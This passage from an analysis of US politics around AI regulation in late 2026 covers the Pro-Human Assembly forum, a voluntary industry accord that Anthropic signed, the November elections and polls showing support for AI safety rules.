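On 15 September, while officials were attacking effective altruism, Bernie Sanders and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon headlined a forum in Washington called the Pro-Human Assembly. According to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, lawmakers, researchers and industry insiders there called for much tougher oversight of AI. The same day Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, demanded mandatory safeguards and a testing regime. Earlier that month Sanders had proposed a ban on developing superintelligence. Bannon is much harder than Amodei to dismiss as a Bay Area altruist, so his involvement probably protected the cause among some Republicans better than any denial could.

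The White House also softened its position somewhat. On 29 September, two weeks after the "hoax" remark, Trump announced that technology leaders had signed what he called a "constitution" to police themselves. Anthropic signed it, NDTV Profit reported, only five days after Axios published the memo. The accord is voluntary, so the administration gave up little, and it may have been meant to prevent the laws senators wanted. But officials evidently didn't think Anthropic's links to effective altruism disqualified it from signing.

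The elections of 3 November are a poor test of the campaign. Shortly before them, Democrats led Republicans by 52% to 44% among likely voters, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Democrats lead Republicans in House vote choice* (2026), a repost of ABC's report. Their lead among registered voters had grown from 3 points in July to 8, over a period that included the campaign. But in the same poll 71% called petrol unaffordable and 75% rated the economy negatively, with a war in Iran pushing up fuel prices. Few people told AP-NORC that either party was better on AI, and Fox had found no clear advantage in April. Democrats won some notable races, such as Rob Sand's for governor of Iowa, but those results don't show what voters think of effective altruism.

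Support for regulation outlasted the election. From 13 to 17 November, YouGov Blue surveyed 1,000 voters for Demand Progress, a campaign group. The group's report, *Voters Want to Pause NVIDIA's China Chip Sales*, described broad support for government rules on AI safety. Demand Progress wanted that result, and most of its questions concerned Nvidia, so the finding deserves less weight. But it agrees with a poll by Quinnipiac, a university with no campaign to run, which found 86% support for independent safety standards. In AP-NORC's October poll, 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.
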